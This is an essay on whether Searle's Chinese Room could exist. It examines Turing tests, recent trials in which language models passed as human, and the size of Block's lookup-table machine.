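# Could the Chinese Room Exist? Symbol-Only Machines, the Turing Test and Searle's Argument

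## Searle's room and what it takes for granted

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. Slips of Chinese writing come in, and he follows a book of English instructions that tells him which Chinese characters to send back. His replies are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle used the story to argue against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands because of its program. The person in the room does everything such a computer would do and still understands no Chinese. Searle therefore concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding.

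Searle (1980) présented the argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with more than two dozen commentaries, and philosophers have debated it ever since. Many of the critics covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* grant that the room could exist but dispute Searle's conclusion. Others deny that the scenario is possible. Their objection deserves separate treatment because much of it depends on how thick the book would have to be and how long the person would take over each reply.

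### Turing's imitation game

The standard the room has to meet comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The questions can be about anything. In his sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and spends about thirty seconds on an addition before giving the wrong answer. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits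 would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Those figures are part of his forecast, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the length of the conversation and the pass rate as adjustable settings of the test. "Turing test" now means any test in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human.

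Turing's paper also describes most of the elements of Searle's room. To explain what a digital computer is, Turing started with a human computer, a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book, may not depart from them, and has all the paper he wants. In the machine, a stored program replaces the book. Two years earlier, Turing had described a chess program for what he called a paper machine, a human operator following plain-language instructions. The operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the moves he writes down are chess moves. Searle's room is much the same, with Chinese in place of chess.

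### The set-up, and the supposition inside it

Searle's immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or tipping. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's machines could answer such questions too, because they held a "script", a stored representation of the kind of knowledge people have about restaurants.

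Searle then puts himself in the machine's place. He is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles. A second batch arrives, together with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which connect its symbols with the first two batches and tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes. He can follow the rules because they are formal, meaning that he only has to recognise symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. For comparison, he also answers questions about English stories, and he does so by understanding them.

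So far this is roughly Schank's program with a person doing the machine's work. Searle then takes a much larger step. He asks the reader to suppose that he gets so good at following the instructions, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He doesn't explain how the programmers manage this. Searle (1990) retold the story for *Scientific American* in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, and again simply supposed a rule book good enough to produce the right answers. The sample question in that version is about his favourite colour, and the characters he sends back mean that it is blue, though he also likes green a lot.

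The philosopher David Cole, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, complained that the conversation in Searle's story is "seriously under specified". Schank's programs could handle a few third-person questions about what happened in a restaurant, but Searle wants his conclusion to hold for any conversation that people have with each other, including questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Cole used this point to argue that the answers are not Searle's, so that if anyone understands Chinese here it is someone other than Searle. The gap between restaurant questions and open conversation matters just as much for whether the room could exist. Programmers had more or less written a rule book for restaurant stories by 1977. Open conversation requires a general ability to reply sensibly to most of what a judge might say, and success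 with restaurants is poor evidence that anyone can write a rule book for that.

Late in the 1980 paper, Searle comes closest to arguing that the room could exist. He writes that a system could match people's abilities in some area and still lack intentionality, the philosophers' word for a mental state's being about something, and he calls this "both conceptually and empirically possible". His example is his desk adding machine, which is a fair example of a capacity without understanding but gives no reason to think that a rule book for Chinese conversation can be written. In the 1990 article, he similarly says that he would have no difficulty programming his computer to print "I love you, Suzy". He surely could, but printing one sentence is much easier than keeping up a conversation.

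Searle left the matter there because he was arguing against defenders of strong AI, who already expected programs to match native speakers. He assumed for the sake of argument that they were right, and argued that even complete success would not amount to understanding. That is a reasonable way to argue with them, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the program, or the room, is possible.

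### What the rule book may contain

A judge could easily expose a rule book that worked like a phrasebook, pairing incoming characters with fixed replies, because it would give the same answer every time the judge repeated a question. People often imagine Searle's rule book this way, and the 1990 version encourages this. Its rules match Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, and its one sample rule has Searle take a sign from one basket and put it next to a sign from another.

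Searle actually allows far more than a phrasebook. He says the person can have "any formal program you like", and he applies the argument to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (which carried out typed orders about toy blocks), Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program ELIZA, and "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules, and it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The book can therefore contain any computer program. The person can also do more than look things up, because Searle includes scratch paper and pencils for calculations in the system. The instructions can have the person keep notes on the conversation and work things out from them. Searle even considers a program that simulates the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, with the person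 opening and closing water valves that stand in for the synapses. He denies that this would understand anything, but he accepts that the person could run the program. The phrasebook is one very simple rule book among all these. The table imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which stores a reply for every possible conversation, is another very simple one, despite its size.

This generosity makes the phrase "purely symbolic" ambiguous. It can mean that a system's inputs and outputs are symbols, told apart by their shapes. It can also mean that the system produces its outputs by following explicit rules written by people, such as Schank's scripts. A neural network that processes text is purely symbolic only in the first sense. Such a network is a program made of many simple units whose connections have numerical strengths, and a training procedure sets those strengths by adjusting them over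 many examples. When an ordinary digital computer runs the network, it takes in text as numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions, and puts out text as numbers. Nobody has written a rule about hamburgers anywhere inside it. The large language models behind ChatGPT are networks of this sort.

Only the inputs and outputs matter for the Chinese Room, and Searle himself took this view. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had argued that his argument does not apply to brain-like networks, which have many units working in parallel. Searle answered that a serial machine, taking one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel machine can, and that researchers usually ran their networks on serial machines anyway. The argument, he wrote, "applies to any computational system". He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who know no Chinese and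 do the work of a network's nodes and synapses. The Churchlands thought that understanding might emerge from a large enough gym, and that dispute continues. But Searle's reply leaves little doubt that the rule book could consist of instructions for arithmetic and page after page of numbers.

The programmers in the story therefore need a method that produces a working book, but they need not know any rules for conversing in Chinese. Turing had already allowed for this in 1950, when he wanted to admit to his test machines whose engineers had built them by largely experimental methods and could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

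In reply to critics who wanted to give the computer a body, Searle imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the symbols arriving, unknown to him, from a television camera. The person inside sees only more squiggles, so this room also technically meets the definition of purely symbolic. But unlike the original room, which receives only written Chinese, it receives continuous information about its surroundings, so a conclusion about one room may not apply to the other.

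### Possible in which sense?

The objection Searle met most often, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols, and that this whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by supposing that the person memorises the rules and symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and since he still understands no Chinese, Searle concludes that the system does not either. Cole and Block have both objected that the memorised program would be more like a second person in the same head, one who speaks only Chinese. Searle's answer also requires one person to memorise a rule book that could otherwise be kept in a library, however long it was, and whether anyone could do that is a further question.

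Searle says that a man could do this sort of thing "in principle", which can leave unclear what kind of possibility he means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), Caesar says he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked. Cleopatra replies that he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her there. Both are right, because they mean different things by "could". People arguing about whether the Chinese Room could exist can easily disagree for the same reason, so we need to distinguish three senses of the word.

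Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, even if the laws of nature rule it out. A married bachelor is logically impossible, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. A rule book a trillion light years thick is strange but logically possible, because it involves no contradiction.

Physical possibility is a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines something as physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics. A train travelling at 150 miles an hour is physically possible, but one travelling faster than light is not. (Philosophers also use the term "nomologically possible", from the Greek word for law.) For the room, it makes sense to consider the resources of the actual universe as well as its laws, because a book with more pages than there are atoms to make them from might break no law of physics,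 yet nobody could ever produce it.

Practical possibility is narrower still. It covers only what people can achieve with the time, materials and techniques they have or could acquire. Counting aloud to a trillion, for example, is practically impossible because it would take more than 30,000 years at one number a second, although neither logic nor physics rules it out.

Whatever is practically possible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but neither implication holds in reverse. Searle does not say which kind of possibility his argument requires. Turing asked only whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in his game. A common reconstruction of Searle's argument starts from the claim that "there is a program" for conversing in Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim can be read as "there could be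 a program", which leaves open what kind of possibility is meant.

Whether the Chinese Room could exist depends on which kind of rule book it contains and what sense of "possible" is meant. The book may be a lookup table, with a ready-made reply for every possible course of the conversation, or a computing rule book, which gives a procedure the person follows to work out each reply. A table requires more storage and a procedure requires more of the person's time, so a room that is impossible with one may be possible with the other.

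## What a rigorous Turing test demands, and what machines have passed

Whichever kind of rule book the room contains, its replies have to pass for those of a native Chinese speaker. How good the book must be depends on who judges the replies and for how long. A suspicious linguist with an afternoon to ask questions will be much harder to fool than a stranger chatting idly for two minutes, who may accept almost anything. Searle's phrase "absolutely indistinguishable" covers every judge and every length of conversation, so no finite test could show that a machine meets that standard. But some tests come much closer to it than others, and machines have now passed several.

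### What makes a test lenient or strict

A judge with five minutes has time for only a few questions, and a program may get through them with small talk. In two hours, the judge can teach the witness (the person or machine being questioned) a new word game, ask why a joke is funny, or return to something the witness said at the start.

Restricting the topic makes a test easier to pass, and the choice of character can too. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman played a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and ignorance. It fooled a third of them in five-minute chats, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test.

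The judge's skill matters too. Turing's forecast concerned an average interrogator, but a judge who knows how chatbots work can target their weaknesses. A well-prepared judge might ask questions like Robert French's, which try to identify machines by testing for the unconscious associations that people have.

Turing tests also differ in whether the machine competes with a human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one participant and decides whether it is a person. In a three-party test, like Turing's original game, the judge questions a person and a machine side by side and has to pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that this is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real person, not just an imagined one. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

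Two-party scores are also hard to interpret, because judges often mistake people for machines. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an earlier two-party test by the same researchers, in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 49.7 per cent of games. This was clearly worse than the result for actual people, whom judges recognised as people in only 66 per cent of games.

People disagree about what score counts as a pass. If judges may be right up to 70 per cent of the time, as in Turing's forecast, a machine has to fool them in only three games out of ten. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) reports that later writers often use a threshold of about 30 per cent. Jones and Bergen set a higher threshold, under which a machine passes if the share of games in which judges pick it as the human is not significantly below 50 per cent. Turing himself compared the machine with a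 man imitating a woman, so applying his standard would mean running the man-and-woman game as well.

The number of games matters because a machine can do well in any single conversation by luck. Only a long run of successful conversations is good evidence that it can reply sensibly in general. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has worked out this inference in detail.

Turing's forecast is lenient on nearly all these counts. Block assumed a longer test, of one hour, when he described his table of stored conversations. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a much stricter Turing test by the end of 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each candidate, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The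 judges must not know the human candidates personally or by reputation. All the candidates may invent life histories, so having to lie doesn't put the machine at a disadvantage.

The computer must then meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A committee picks the judges, with Kurzweil and Kapor (or their representatives) holding two of its three seats. The committee could choose experts, but the rules don't require this.

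The interviews are long, but each trial produces only three verdicts on the computer. If each judge independently has a 30 per cent chance of taking it for a person, the chance that at least two of the three do so is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22 per cent. A machine that judges usually identify could therefore meet the first condition by luck. The ranking and the requirement of at least three trials per session make this less likely, although the rules don't say how to combine the trials' results.

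The bet appears to be undecided so far. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000 and reports that Kurzweil refused to count Eugene Goostman as a pass. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the site Metaculus how the bet would turn out, and they have put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent.

### The Jones and Bergen trials

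The strongest evidence that machines can pass a three-party test comes from trials that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego. They released their first results as a preprint in 2025, and the journal *PNAS* published the full study, which added a longer trial, in May 2026.

The participants were 126 undergraduates at the university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and the other to a machine, and could ask about anything in messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes the judge had to say which witness was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation ran to only eight messages, so the judge sent each witness about four.

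The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and the 1960s program ELIZA. Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two written instructions. The minimal version told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included background, such as recent news and, for games with the undergraduates, the current psychology courses. The persona version added a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

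The table gives the percentage of games in which judges picked the machine as the human. Judges who were only guessing would pick it 50 per cent of the time.

| Machine and instruction | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
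| Llama-3.1-405B, minimal | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

In both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than the people it competed against. Llama's overall score was close to what guessing would produce. The evidence for Llama is weaker among the undergraduates, who picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 55 per cent, so these students may have had a slight ability to spot it.

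A score near 50 per cent could also mean that the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Judges picked the person over ELIZA in more than three-quarters of games, so most of them must have been paying attention. ELIZA's 23 per cent also shows how lenient Turing's forecast was, since a program that mostly turns the user's words back into questions came within a few points of the 30 per cent needed to meet it. GPT-4.5 and Llama exceeded 30 per cent even with the minimal instruction.

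The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, and without it neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do it. One might object that the researchers who wrote the persona deserve some of the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into the model. The objection hardly matters for the Chinese Room, because Searle's programmers can write whatever they like in the rule book, including instructions for playing a shy nineteen-year-old.

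How the judges used their few messages matters more. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and humour in 50 per cent, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make the model ignore its instructions, but few did either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because the models' training text includes many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

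Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, which would explain how a machine can beat real people. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticizes simplified tests more harshly, arguing that a pass may show only that developers can tune a machine for a format in which people judge badly. This criticism is somewhat persuasive for eight-message chats.

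Jones and Bergen also ran 15-minute games with 205 new participants from Prolific, who could not finish early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Over 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per game, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Llama and ELIZA had both scored about ten percentage points higher with Prolific judges in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they still could not reliably tell the language models from people.

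*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, a review article, treats Turing's original version of the test as passed, and that seems right for short conversations with ordinary judges. Searle only supposed that a rule book for open conversation existed. Llama and GPT-5 are programs that exchange only text with the judge, and they can sustain a 15-minute conversation on any subject the judge raises, so a rule book good enough for that does exist.

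### Longer conversations and better judges

Machines have not passed every recent trial. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran a three-player game with no time limit and followed Turing's instructions as closely as possible, including a round in which a man imitated a woman. Only one participant mistook the machine for the human. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain why machines succeeded in other trials.

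The 15-minute trial makes that explanation less likely but can't rule it out for much longer games. The choice of model probably matters more. Temtsin's machine was GPT-4, and Jones and Bergen note that judges in other three-party tests identified older language models as machines more than 90 per cent of the time. No one has repeated Temtsin's experiment with a model that passes the shorter tests, so we don't know how such a model would do with unlimited time.

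The largest recent study is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). It covers 37 AI systems, 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests across six tasks. Three of the tasks are visual, and only one is conversation. The September 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the conversation task in detail. The researchers collected written conversations of up to 24 messages between two people, between a person and a machine, or between two machines. Other people then read all or part of a conversation and labelled each speaker as human or AI.

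These judges labelled human speakers as human 66 per cent of the time and machines as human 53 per cent of the time. The 13-point gap means that they could still tell people and machines apart to some extent. Many of the machines were old, including versions of GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot 3. Longer conversations helped the judges only slightly.

Judges also identify machines much more easily when they can question them than when they only read a finished conversation, as the same researchers showed with a live three-party version. Each judge questioned one person and GPT-3.5, and the judges identified the machine every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed itself by answering that, as an AI program, it could not discuss a subject. Zhang and colleagues then ran 188 new trials with 28 judges, using Llama-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, and the judges made some mistakes. They were more accurate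 when there were more exchanges, up to the maximum of eight. This is some evidence that longer questioning helps judges identify weaker models. Jones and Bergen, who used stronger models, found that the number of messages had no such effect in their 15-minute games.

There is much less evidence on expert judges. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine responses but no better at recognising human ones. In Jones and Bergen's trials, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. These findings are compatible because someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know much about how it fails. But the 33 experts judged ready-made responses and could not ask their own questions. Jones and Bergen say that tests with experts, and tests lasting an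 hour or more, still need to be done.

AI systems don't yet make reliable expert judges either. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to classify single sentences from the conversations, and it was right about two-thirds of the time. But it did slightly worse than human judges on sentences from systems it had not seen in training. General-purpose chatbots can do very badly. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports a study in which seven of them identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

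Speech is also harder for machines to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, human judges correctly told people from machines about 73 per cent of the time. This limits current machines but not the Chinese Room, which only has to deal with writing.

### Outside English

All the successful trials described above were in English, but Searle's room has to work in Chinese. A language model learns from text, so it might do much worse in a language with less text than English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland in May 2026. They expected the machine to fail because Finnish has much less written text than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Also, in earlier imitation games of the same kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland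 had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

In each of their 36 games, a judge sent written questions in Finnish to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 and compared the two answers. The researchers described the experiment to the model, asked it to suggest a suitable persona instruction, and used what it produced. The model proposed playing an ordinary Finnish student or working adult who writes casually, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. This partly answers Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to appear human. However, the researchers added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped.

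At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the person, 16 chose the machine, and 3 were undecided. The machine passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance. But the sample was small, and the result among the 33 judges who decided is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. The trial also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check whether these judges could identify a machine at all.

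In 23 exchanges a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, which helps to explain the judges' errors. Fifteen of those verdicts were wrong, two were right and six were undecided. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, or tested the known limits of language models. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone could not make a machine seem more human than a real competitor. The Finnish results give some reason to doubt that, at least for judges who rely heavily on style. Judges who knew how well the model could write casual Finnish might have done better.

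The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant was a judge in one game and a human respondent in another at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions. As a test of sustained conversation, the games were closer to Jones and Bergen's five-minute games than to Block's hour-long test.

Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test, in 2025, in which a language model had to pass as a rock climber. It knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A model that succeeds in ordinary conversation may therefore still fail with a specialised group of judges.

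There seems to be no published three-party trial in Chinese. Chinese has far more written text for a model to learn from than Finnish does, so after the Finnish result it would be surprising if the language alone made a good model fail. That reasoning doesn't extend to the many languages that, unlike Finnish, have very little written text, and no trial appears to have tested whether a machine could pass in one of them.

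### Which demands machines have met

The table sets the results against the demands that a strict test would make.

| Demand | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast: five minutes, average judges, right no more than 70 per cent of the time | Yes, by a wide margin with a persona | Yes in Finnish, in a small trial |
| Judge free to choose the topic | Yes | Yes in Finnish |
| Human competitor, with judges no better than chance | Yes with a persona, for up to 15 minutes | Yes in Finnish, over about five questions |
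| Large number of games | Yes, more than 1,400 | No, only 36 in Finnish |
| An hour or more of sustained conversation | No trial with a model that passes shorter tests | No trial |
| Expert judges asking their own questions | No trial | No trial |
| Two-hour interviews under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules | No trial | No trial |

The bottom three rows are tests for which experiments are missing, rather than tests that machines failed. Machines may already be able to pass an hour-long test with expert judges, especially as companies have released stronger models since GPT-5. But an hour allows far more possible conversations than five minutes, so success in short chats is weak evidence of what a machine would do after the first hundred messages. In the test closest to Searle's story, prepared native speakers would question the machine in Chinese for several hours, and nobody appears to have run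 it.

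## A rule book that lists every conversation

With a large enough lookup table, the person in the room could pass even that test just by finding the right entry. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, raised this possibility in 1956. They took Turing to define thinking as the ability to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time, and objected that a machine could in principle satisfy this definition with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". It would merely look up each response in a kind of dictionary, which is not what people usually mean by thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes their remark in his introduction to a 2004 edition of Turing's paper.

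Block described such a machine in much more detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses", whatever the other party says. A machine that had this capacity but plainly lacked intelligence would refute that view.

### Block's machine

Block calls a series of sentences a typable string if a person could type them one after another within the hour his test lasts. A typable string is also a sensible string if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party's contributions are reasonable. If the judge goes first and each side types one sentence per turn, the even-numbered sentences have to be reasonable, but the judge's can be anything. Nonsense counts as a reasonable reply if the judge asks for it.

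Block then imagines a very large and clever team listing every sensible string. He expects the team to find that convincing replies require a definite personality with a definite history. He suggests using his Aunt Bertha's, and imagines that her nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions.

The machine that uses the list is very simple. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. Block also describes a version that searches a tree instead of a list. In the tree, each remark the judge might make leads to a single prepared reply, and each reply leads to all the remarks the judge might make next.

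A tiny tree shows how this works. Suppose the judge has two turns and can ask only "Do you have a cat?" and "What was my last question?" If the judge asks about the cat first, the machine types "Yes, an old tabby." It then answers a second cat question with "I've just told you, a tabby", and the other question with "Whether I have a cat." If the judge starts with "What was my last question?", the machine types "You haven't asked me one yet." It then answers the cat question with "Yes, an old tabby", and a repeat of the first question with "You asked what your last question was." The machine only keeps its place in the tree, which is enough to make it seem to remember the conversation.

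This tree holds six replies, two for the first turn and four for the second. A third turn would add eight more and a fourth would add sixteen. If the judge can choose among n remarks at each turn and the test lasts t turns, the tree needs n + n² + … + nᵗ replies. Even with only two remarks to choose from at each turn, a fifty-turn test would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ replies.

In Searle's room, the tree could be a book in which each page lists the Chinese remarks that might come next, with a reply to each and the number of the page to turn to. The page number is the only record of the conversation so far. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, explain that the entries have to cover whole conversations because a table of replies to single sentences would have no good answer if the judge asked what the first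 question had been.

Timing could also reveal the machine. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) notes that Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He therefore stores with each reply the times at which the machine types each character. The judge's timing is a worse problem, because a judge could type the same sentence slowly and then quickly and ask which was which. A table that covered every possible typing rhythm would be vastly larger. McDermott avoids this by having each of the judge's messages arrive whole, as the slips of paper do in Searle's room.

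### Why the table is finite

The table is finite because the judge can type only a limited number of characters in an hour, chosen from a limited set. With k different characters and time to type at most N, the judge can produce at most (k + 1)ᴺ different inputs, where the extra 1 allows for typing nothing. Chinese has thousands of characters, so k is large but still finite. Each entry also needs a sensible reply, and one always exists because a competent speaker can find something reasonable to say to any message, even if only that it makes no sense. The table is therefore logically possible for a test of any fixed length.

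The same reasoning applies to much longer conversations. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson generously allows two people 10²⁰ bits of conversation before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table of every possible conversation history up to that length would be finite, though almost all of it would be nonsense and it would not fit in the observable universe.

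Block's machine relies on a very long list, which is the same kind of thing as a short one, and short lists exist. So there is little force in the objection, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the machine may be logically impossible because not everything people can conceive of is possible. In a test of fixed length, the judge has to finish typing each question, so only finitely many questions can come up. This answers an objection that Gauvrit and colleagues consider, which is that people can make some sense of "the meaning of meaning", "the meaning of the meaning of meaning" and so on, with no obvious limit, and a finite table could not hold all of these phrases.

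### Counting the conversations

Block estimates the size of his list when he answers the objection that combinatorial explosion makes the machine impossible. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them are also meaningful. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, counting both sides. Each of the 100 places could hold any of the 10¹⁵ sentences, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

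This figure is too high in one respect, because it counts strings in which the machine's sentences have nothing to do with the judge's. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's fifty sentences multiply, and the number of complete branches falls to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰. But the figure is also too low, because judges sometimes type nonsense, and the tree needs a good reply to that as well.

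McDermott allows for some of it. A 500-character message made up from the 95 ordinary keyboard characters can take 95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸, different forms. He reduces this to roughly 3 × 10³⁶⁷ by restricting the judge to the 10,000 commonest words plus a few invented ones and some punctuation. Over fifty exchanges, that gives more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ branches. (His own preprint says about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which looks like a slip in the multiplication, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports 10²²²⁷⁸ from the version published in 2014. All three numbers are hopelessly large.)

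Even a table of much shorter conversations would be too large to build. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers conversations of 100 words in total, about a minute of talk, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A table of these would need (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

### Block's replies to the charge of impossibility

Block accepts that the numbers are enormous but says he needs only logical possibility. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence, even in a universe with different laws, so one coherent counterexample refutes the definition. Block thinks his machine is one. He says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun.

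This works against anyone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but Copeland argues that Turing never did. Turing called success in the game a criterion for thinking, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said he was not trying to give a definition. Copeland reads him as claiming only that, in the actual world, anything that plays the game well thinks. A table that could exist only in a very different world does not refute that claim. In the same radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman complained about imagined chess programs that would take thousands of millions of years to run, and Turing agreed that all the real technical difficulty lay in this "time factor". Block's reply establishes only that a Chinese Room with a table is logically possible.

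Block also suggests that his machine may be physically possible. He says that the physics of 1981 does not rule out infinitely divisible matter in some part of the universe. If such matter exists, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. He imagines electron-sized creatures making the recordings for us. Physicists now have strong reasons to think that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information, so this is not a promising way to show that the table could exist.

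His more practical suggestion is to shrink the table by restricting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with only 850 words, or by using trees in place of lists. Neither helps enough. Block's figure of 10⁷⁵⁰ already includes the saving from using a tree. Basic English would reduce the number of 100-word conversations from 10⁴⁰⁰ to about 10²⁹³, but only if the judge agreed to use no other words, which no strict test would require. Even if the judge had only ten remarks to choose from at each turn, fifty turns would produce 10⁵⁰ branches, which is about the number of atoms in the Earth.

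Block also points out that the machine need not do better than people, who misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject. A machine imitating an Aunt Bertha who blathers on whatever is said to her needs fewer stored replies, because the same reply can follow many different remarks. He therefore proposes combining a fairly small number of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. But Jones and Bergen's judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, and a blathering machine would compare badly with an attentive human competitor. When the trees don't cover a remark, the machine has only its tricks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this weakness of partial tables with multiplication, since a table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12.

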